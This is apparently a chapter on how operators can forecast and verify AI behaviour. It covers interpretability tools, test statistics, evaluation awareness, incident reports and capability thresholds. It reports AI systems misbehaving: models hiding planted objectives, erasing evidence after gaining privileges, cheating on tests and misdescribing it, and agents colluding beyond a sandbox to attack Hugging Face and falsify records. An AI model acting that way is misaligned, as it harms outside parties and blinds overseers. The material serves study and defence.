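A small trial run is more reliable than either kind of forecast. Ye's team found all its data sets by fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 82% produced the same habit in a model of the same family eight times larger. For 72%, the habit appeared in all five of the other models tested, though this fell to 53% for the sets that AI forecasters had found hardest to predict. An operator can therefore fine-tune a small model on a new data set, fine-tune a copy on harmless data of the same kind, and compare the two. If the new data makes the small model more likely to threaten users, it will probably do the same to the large one. The trial does not predict the size of the effect, and some data sets did not produce their side effects again when the team repeated the training.

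The operator can also expect training to reduce a known failure in situations like the training examples, and can use several varied benchmarks plus a hidden one to check whether the improvement extends to other situations. The operator can expect a model to learn any exploit that it can find and that its training exercises reward.

All these predictions concern behaviour that someone has thought to measure. OpenAI's release tests could not detect flattery because none of them measured it, and Anthropic's safety training looked adequate until its models began to work as agents. A trial run also reveals a habit only if the operator asks questions that bring it out. A small model answering single questions will not show effects that appear only in the larger model, or only after many turns of tool use.

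An operator can describe a tendency in its models and still not foresee an incident that results from it. In several cases, Claude models acted without authorisation on real computer systems, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had reported both tendencies in documents published with earlier models.

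## Inspecting a model's internal workings

Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Inspecting those workings could give an operator a reason to expect particular behaviour in situations that no test covers. For example, the behaviour in training of the agent that tidies a computer fitted four deletion rules equally well. If the operator could see that the agent's decision to delete depended on the folder and not on the user's agreement, the operator would know what to expect the first time a user wanted to keep a temporary file.

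An operator can record every activation while a model runs, but each layer produces thousands of unlabelled numbers for every token. Interpretability methods turn these numbers into something a person can use, such as a probability, a list of concepts, a diagram or a paragraph of English, and each kind of output needs its own check.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one chosen property in a model's activations. To detect harmful requests, for example, researchers run the model on many requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and record the activations a at one layer. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that the formula reproduces the labels:

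P(harmful) = σ(w·a + b)

The probe outputs one probability per request. Researchers test it on labelled requests that they did not use to fit it, preferably of a different kind, such as disguised harmful requests. High accuracy on these requests means that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. For example, a model's activations might reveal a writer's native language even if the language has no effect on the answer.

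A second check is to repeat the analysis on a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which probes and more elaborate methods produced plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that seemed to find responses to photographs in a dead salmon.

Probes also go out of date as a model continues to train. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports experiments on small models in which probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The models still contained the information, and a simple correction restored the probes, but an operator that monitors a model during training has to keep recalibrating them.

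### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only the concepts that researchers choose to look for. To find others, researchers first examined individual neurons, each of which contributes one number to a layer's activations. Amodei recounts that some neurons in image models responded to cars or wheels, but most neurons in language models responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

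The explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts:

- Dallas: (1, 0)
- anger: (−0.5, 0.87)
- commas: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron changes with all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. If only one concept is present, someone who knows the three combinations can still tell which it is. If all three are present equally, they cancel out and the activation is (0, 0). The arrangement works because few concepts matter at once.

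A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to recover these combinations. It converts each activation a into a much longer list of numbers f, called features, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Gradient descent lowers the sum of two penalties:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f

Here â is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalizes differences between â and the original activation. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The result is a short list of active features for each token. A person or an AI model then reads the passages in which a feature is most active and names it, for example, "music that expresses discontent".

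Researchers can test a feature's name by using it to predict when the feature will be active in new text. They can also turn the feature up and see how the model responds. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts, so these would be at most about 3% of the total.

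In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary probe detected it almost perfectly, even in kinds of prompts it had not been fitted to. A classifier using about 20 sparse autoencoder features also worked on familiar kinds of prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The features may still help researchers discover concepts, but the simpler probe was better at detecting a known danger.

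Some researchers have since gone back to studying neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Steering

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, as Wang's team did to forecast the effect of a data set. To get the vector for a concept, researchers average the activations for text that contains it and subtract the average activations for similar text without it. Researchers can use steering both to change a model's behaviour and to test what causes it. If adding the vector for "anger" makes the model's answers angrier, the vector affects behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

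Researchers who test a direction by pushing a model's internal activations along it need to compare the effect with that of a random push of the same size, because any large disturbance can change what the model writes. They also have to check that the text remains coherent. Even a successful test shows only that the direction can influence behaviour, not that it is the usual cause of that behaviour.

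### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce a particular output. Researchers first express the model's activations as sparse features. They then run the model on a prompt, estimate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, and discard the weak connections. If a "Dallas" feature contributes 1.2 to a "Texas" feature and everything else contributes 0.3, then "Dallas" accounts for 80% of the "Texas" feature's activation. The graph includes whatever the features fail to capture as unexplained error.

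For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". To check this, Anthropic's researchers replaced the "Texas" features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They used the same method to show that Claude picks a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with that word.

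The researchers reported in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only part of what the model did. Each graph also describes a single prompt. An operator who has seen how Claude finds the capital of Texas can reasonably expect it to find Ohio's in a similar way, but has to test whether it still does so when the question is in a long legal document.

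### Turning activations into text

The newest tools use a language model to describe activations in words. One type, the activation oracle, answers questions about the activations it is given, such as whether the inspected model thinks the user is lying. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training oracles on about a million examples with known answers, which took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. Researchers check an oracle by asking it questions whose answers they know but left out of training.

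Many of the answers that activation oracles give are hard to use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where an activation contains a concept but the oracle does not mention it. An oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question.

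A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The second copy sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.
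3. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and gradient descent improves the second copy's rebuilding.

The team measures success as the share of the variation between activations that survives the round trip:

share = 1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

Here ā is the average activation, so a system that ignored its input and always returned ā would score 0. Both copies first learn from summaries that another Claude model wrote, which brings the share to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

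The tool helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The generated text referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and implied that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for a cause and found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. This is strong confirmation because the training data is independent of the tool.

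The researchers also tested the description by editing it. Opus 4.6 had begun a couplet whose second line would normally end in "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it.

### When a good reconstruction contains false claims

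The training rewards text that lets the second copy rebuild the activation, even if the text is untrue. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can pick out the right activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, "the man with the martini" can direct someone to the right guest even if he is drinking water.

Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from the explanations produced by a released autoencoder for a 7-billion-parameter model, changed each one to a false alternative, and checked whether the reconstruction of the activation got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of them. This figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases where an explanation named a topic that the activation was known to contain. But the reconstruction held up when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations and got much worse when he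 hid their main content words, so it seems to depend on their general theme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion when studying Claude. The explanations often got the subject right but invented details, such as a named historical source that did not appear in the text. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the team trusts repeated themes over single details. But it could check only claims about the text the model had read, and nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's intentions is true.

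Further training does not reliably make a natural language autoencoder's explanations more accurate. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that reconstruction kept improving while the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. Rewarding true claims in a short final stage of training made the explanations more accurate, but rewarding true claims throughout training made the explanations vague.

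Dingeto instead trains the model under study so that chosen information remains easy for a probe to find. In a model with 160 million parameters, independent probes could then separate true claims from false ones much better, even when an adversary had edited the explanation to score well. The operator still has to choose the information in advance, and nobody has tried the method on a leading model.

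### Searching for a planted flaw

Anthropic tested whether these tools help by giving a model a hidden flaw and asking investigators to find it. It trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this. In 2025, three of four human teams found the hidden objective. The fourth team could converse with the model but had no access to its parameters or training data. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

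Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents as investigators. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the explanation of the model's activations mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they had features for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting the biases.

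This result has limits. The autoencoder revealed the connecting idea when researchers applied it just before the middle of the model, but not when they applied it two-thirds of the way through. The autoencoder also did not help the agents find significantly more of the individual biases. When agents could search only the pretraining text, they found the invented documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing.

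Simpler tests have also gone fairly well. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared models before and after they were trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word for most of them. In all these exercises the investigators knew there was something to find and could stop when they found it, whereas an operator inspecting a new model does not know how many flaws it has, if any.

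The tools have also revealed real problems. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. Investigators could already see the clean-up, but text generated from the model's activations helped explain it by describing it as an attempt to avoid detection.

### From a brain scan to a set of monitors

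In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he expected an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, a check-up with a high probability of finding many kinds of faults in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Google DeepMind's team was the first to change direction, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems on which it could measure progress (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). One of the team's examples for this work was a case in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests and found misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time.

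On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but this proved difficult. It now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has real incidents to investigate, including attacks by its models on other people's computer systems.

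Tools that turn activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also take a lot of computation. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens reduces the computation. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging made fabricated answers easier to spot, because the signs of fabrication were spread over a whole passage, but it made a secret word harder to identify, because the word appeared mainly at the start of an answer.

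### How much understanding control requires

The argument for fully understanding a model is that only a complete account could show that something is absent. An operator who has explained 90% of a model cannot rule out a plan to deceive in the rest. But Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had found only a small number of them, by hand. If control depends on a complete account, no operator of a leading model can have control soon.

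Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that researchers should aim for a partial understanding of a model and test it on a specific task. The Russian answers support this view, since Anthropic could trace the fault to the model's training data without knowing how the rest of the model worked. Nanda does not expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he thinks that helping with earlier systems would justify the investment (Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

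An operator could also rely on behaviour alone, because enough varied tests might establish bounds on a system's actions without any theory of what happens inside. The best evidence for this position is a 2026 study that Bazzani and Mossing cite, in which researchers tried to predict whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that used activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript. Such predictions are close to what an operator would want from inspection.

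But transcripts may become less informative as models write down less of their reasoning. Amodei compares looking for deceit by talking to a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answers can be useful but nobody would rely on them. So far, inspecting models' internal workings has done more to explain behaviour that someone had already noticed than to predict behaviour in new situations, which is a reason to use it alongside tests rather than to run fewer of them.

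### Why a clean inspection is weak evidence

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism. If the inspection would find half of all such mechanisms and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%

If the inspection would find 95% of flaws, the chance that the model has one despite a clean result falls to 0.6%. The value of a clean result therefore depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows for flaws that arise naturally. Researchers can estimate it by planting flaws, but they choose flaws they can imagine, and ordinary training may produce ones that are less clear-cut.

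An inspection can miss a mechanism in several ways. A sparse autoencoder may have no feature for the relevant concept, or the concept may be visible only at a layer that nobody examined. Examining only a sample of tokens can also miss it. In one of Fraser-Taliente's tests, explanations from 50 tokens scattered through long answers often failed to mention a suspicion that the model had written out explicitly. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular input).

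Backdoors can also be hard to detect, because most inspection methods examine activations, and a mechanism that the current input does not trigger may leave no trace in them. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem in models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

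Investigators can confirm a positive finding, unlike a negative one, by steering the model or identifying the training data responsible. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but says "failure to do so tells us little". An assessor who receives a report of no flaws should therefore ask which layers, tokens and inputs it covers, and how often the same team, using the same tools, has found flaws that others planted in that model.

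## Judging whether test results will hold in use

An operator that cannot prove a model harmless by inspecting it has to rely largely on tests. Users will make far more requests than testers can, including kinds that nobody tested. A model may also detect a test and behave differently because of it.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Here the limit is about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

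The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But a model that would fail 100,000 times in a billion uses has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so the tests can't reliably distinguish it from a model that never fails. The operator would need three billion tests without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion.

The limit also assumes that the graders notice every failure. If they catch only half, it doubles to 6 in 10,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models for cheating and found that every one attempted it and that they did not reliably admit it when asked. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) describes almost dismissing some real cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The automatic grader had flagged it, but the model had misdescribed its solutions so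 plausibly that the grader seemed wrong.

### The assumption that tests resemble use

The 3/n rule applies only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose one use in 1,000 is a long task with many tools, and the model fails half of those. If the testers asked only short questions, they could run 10,000 tests without seeing a failure. The rule would then give a limit of 300,000 failures in a billion uses, but the long tasks alone would cause 500,000.

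An operator that knows about the long tasks can test them separately, and even ten tests would almost certainly reveal the problem. A random sample of past use would also include some long tasks. Neither method covers a use that begins only after release, perhaps because no earlier model was good enough for it.

The tests also have to be independent. An operator learns little more from ten rewordings of a question than from the question itself, so 10,000 tests built from 100 basic situations may support a limit closer to 3 in 100.

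### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how close each pass came to failure. A model might refuse a request a hundred times and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying on the next try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that the model's answer to each query shows the unwanted behaviour, and use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

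Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the worst case to expect among n queries. The team found that it tends to follow a power law:

−log Q(n) = k / n^d

Researchers fit the constants k and d to the ten highest probabilities in the sample, then put the number of queries expected after release into the formula. A simplified example with two invented measurements shows how quickly the worst case can grow.

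| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query succeeds | |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

Here each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log Q by two-thirds. An operator who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

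Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of the forecasts were that close. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous kind of error. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample instead of the extreme cases.

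Researchers gave a model thousands of different system prompts (standing instructions that adapt it to a job) and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They used samples of these prompts to forecast the highest probability of a bad choice that any prompt would produce. When no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast was off by 14 percentage points on average. A model's answers to such questions may not match how it acts in open-ended work.

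A factor of ten is a large error for a safety decision, but the forecast is much more informative than a count of zero, and it gives the operator a reason to fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. However, the team checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the sample size, and going from 10,000 tests to a billion uses is a factor of 100,000. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, but attackers change their requests once they learn what works.

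### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results no longer represent ordinary use, even if the testers copied every request from real users, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct this.

The highest recent figure comes from AISI's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. A model can consider the possibility without believing it, and a careful model might also consider it in ordinary work. The operator needs to know how this affects the model's behaviour. The table shows what 10,000 clean tests would establish if a model suspected a test in 96% of them and never in real use.

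| Effect of suspicion on misconduct | 95% upper limit in real use | Failures in a billion uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Reduces it by four-fifths | 13 in 10,000 | 1.3 million |
| Stops it completely | 75 in 10,000 | 7.5 million |

In the last row, only the 400 tests that the model did not suspect provide any evidence.

Anthropic has looked for signs that its models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Investigators with interpretability tools examine the records of automated audits, and a judge model scores whether the suspicion affected a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that suspicion affected a choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 audits, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse,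 or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the results.

Peralice measured the effect directly, in one artificial environment where models tend to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The results come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a hint to behave well. Still, operators need this kind of comparison, and a developer could easily repeat it across many environments.

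An operator cannot measure a model's awareness of being tested just by reading its output. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that in AISI's tests, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Training can increase awareness without anyone intending it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on tests of OpenAI models, describes one reinforcement learning run in which awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, and some alignment training that at least doubled it.

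### Attempts to correct for awareness

One remedy is to make the test harder to recognise. Builders of test environments try to give realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. A better model detects smaller inconsistencies, so the environments have to keep improving as models do. Another remedy is to steer the model's activations away from the idea of a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but if the model then behaved well, it would still be unclear whether the steering had worked.

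OpenAI also collects evidence outside formal tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists monitoring during training, monitoring of models used inside the company, and auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. Records of real internal work most closely match customer use, though employees do different work from the public.

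A model's belief that it is being tested matters for bad results too, since it may do something harmful because it thinks the victims are not real. In nine of 43 runs of an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

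They therefore recommend counting misconduct in a test as important evidence of a flaw, even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because a model that is merely cautious would also behave well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the test. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it comes from better training, but not if it comes from awareness of the test.

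### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, shows how far AI agents' behaviour can depart from what their operator expects. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a security benchmark called ExploitGym, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It found that about 1,200 of them had made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

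Benchmarks gave some warning of this hacking ability. The best Cybench score at the end of 2025 was well above the survey forecast that Epoch AI reviewed, and anyone following such scores could have expected leading models to be able to break into some real systems. But the scores measure agents working alone on set exercises. Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time, so the benchmarks understated what many agents could do together.

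The larger surprise was what the agents were inclined to do. Within hours of making contact with one another, they had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automatic scorer, which they thought would reject answers obtained by cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately to steal the answers, and that any notes between them were incidental. She was also surprised by how much the agents helped one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, although the benchmark's scoring did not reward this. Others worked on falsifying records of their actions, which Cotra had not seen agents attempt in a sophisticated way before.

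Tests of single agents would have been a poor guide to this behaviour even if the agents could not tell they were being tested. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a channel to reach the others. A test of 100 agents would miss this behaviour 99% of the time, but a run of 30,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such agent. The other agents would then only have to find the channel. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% soon joined in. The agents' failures were not independent, so an operator could not have estimated the size of the incident by multiplying the failure rate per agent by the number of agents.

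The tasks were also unusual. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require, and some agents had the budget to keep trying for days. OpenAI concluded that its agents behaved worst when they had a seemingly impossible task and plenty of time (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from the hardest 22%. Testing only solvable tasks would have given an operator little evidence about how its agents respond to impossible ones.

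In this case the agents knew they were in a test, and they tried to falsify their records because they believed a scorer would read them. Knowing about a test can therefore make behaviour better or worse, so an operator can't correct for this effect by assuming that agents always behave worse in real use than in tests.

The incident is uncertain evidence of how released products behave. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and none had the safeguards of its public products. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigators worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Most came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents in general behave this way. To read so much material, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6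 Sol itself, and they warn that its summaries contained errors and may have been too charitable.

Agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since May, and Forlini reports that OpenAI found unintended communication rose sharply as training went on. A company that had plotted the number of these messages could have extrapolated the rise, as others extrapolate benchmark scores. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The signals are clearer partly in hindsight, because a large training run produces many oddities that lead to nothing. Still, much of this failure came from not measuring a tendency that was already visible.

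### Correcting forecasts through staged release

An operator can make up for a poor forecast by releasing a model to a few users, watching for failures and then expanding. Suppose the first stage brings n uses and no failures. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then about 3/n, so a next stage with g times as many uses should bring at most about 3g failures. That is up to 30 failures for a tenfold expansion and 6 for a doubling, however large the previous stage was. Expanding in stages provides evidence from real use and avoids extrapolating from 10,000 tests to a billion uses in one step.

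The operator has to notice failures before it expands the system's use, and some kinds take much longer to notice than others. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update after three days. The Hugging Face attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. For a service with 100 million uses a day, a week's delay means 700 million more uses at the old failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January intrusion by one of the company's models that the company discovered in August. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

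Staged release also requires that early users resemble later ones and that the model and its tools stay the same at each expansion. A first stage with a few hundred agents would not have shown what tens of thousands do together. If the operator gives agents longer budgets or lets them communicate, it is starting a new first stage, however many uses have passed without a failure. Because operators using staged release learn from failures, it suits harms that people can survive and repair, such as bad advice or a brief intrusion. It cannot justify a release in which a single failure might be catastrophic.

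Incident reports let other operators learn from a failure without repeating it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest security tests after the Mythos 5 incident, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of them. METR has proposed that AI companies log every such incident and have the most serious ones investigated in depth (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

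To be useful for forecasting, a report must give the number of comparable runs as well as the number of failures. Other evaluators can use a rate such as nine runs out of 43, but they can't get a usable rate from Anthropic's four incidents among 481 million transcripts, because most of those agents probably had no chance to reach an outside system. Companies also have to report failures that nobody else has noticed. The forum post *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* argues that the public learned of the July attack partly because Hugging Face announced it first, and calls for mandatory logging and reporting. The attack happened during a test, before any release, so operators need to watch for failures before they have customers.

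## Setting limits and safety margins from uncertain forecasts

When a single failure could be catastrophic, an operator has to decide in advance how capable a model may become before the operator adds safeguards or stops. Companies call this level a capability threshold. The operator also has to choose what to measure, how much margin to leave, how often to test, and what to do when a model crosses the threshold.

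### Choosing a measure

| Measure | When the operator knows it | Main weakness as a basis for limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation | Before the run | Leaves out better methods |
| Pretraining loss | Forecast before the run, measured during it | Leaves out post-training |
| Capability index | After post-training | No fixed link to any particular danger |
| Dangerous-capability tests | After post-training and elicitation | Slow and imprecise |
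| Speed of AI-led research | Months after it changes | Hard to separate AI's contribution from other causes |

Dangerous-capability tests are the measures most closely connected to harm, while those an operator can know earliest are the least connected. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or nuclear weapons. To test for this ability, evaluators can compare how often novices succeed at a simulation of key steps in an attack with and without the model.

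Such trials are rarely large enough to give a clear answer. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1 to 31. If the operator had set its limit at 20 points, the estimate would be under the limit but the upper end of the interval would be well over it. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 7 to 23, which still extends past the limit. A cautious operator would treat the limit as crossed if the upper end exceeds it, until a larger trial shows otherwise.

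A capability index is more precise, but an operator cannot tell from a score of 160 whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Different versions of an index can also give different scores. According to the web page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal version draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two sets, so a regulator could not compare Anthropic's scores with Epoch's public ones.

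### Compute thresholds in law

Training computation appeals to legislators as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before a run starts. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a law covering only models above that line would miss some of the most capable ones.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, draws the same conclusion in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He says relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, it called 10²⁶ a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

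Lowering the training compute limit helps only for a while. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress. After that, a developer could use fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ when the lower limit took effect. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would cover more developers whose models are not dangerous. McCandlish wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

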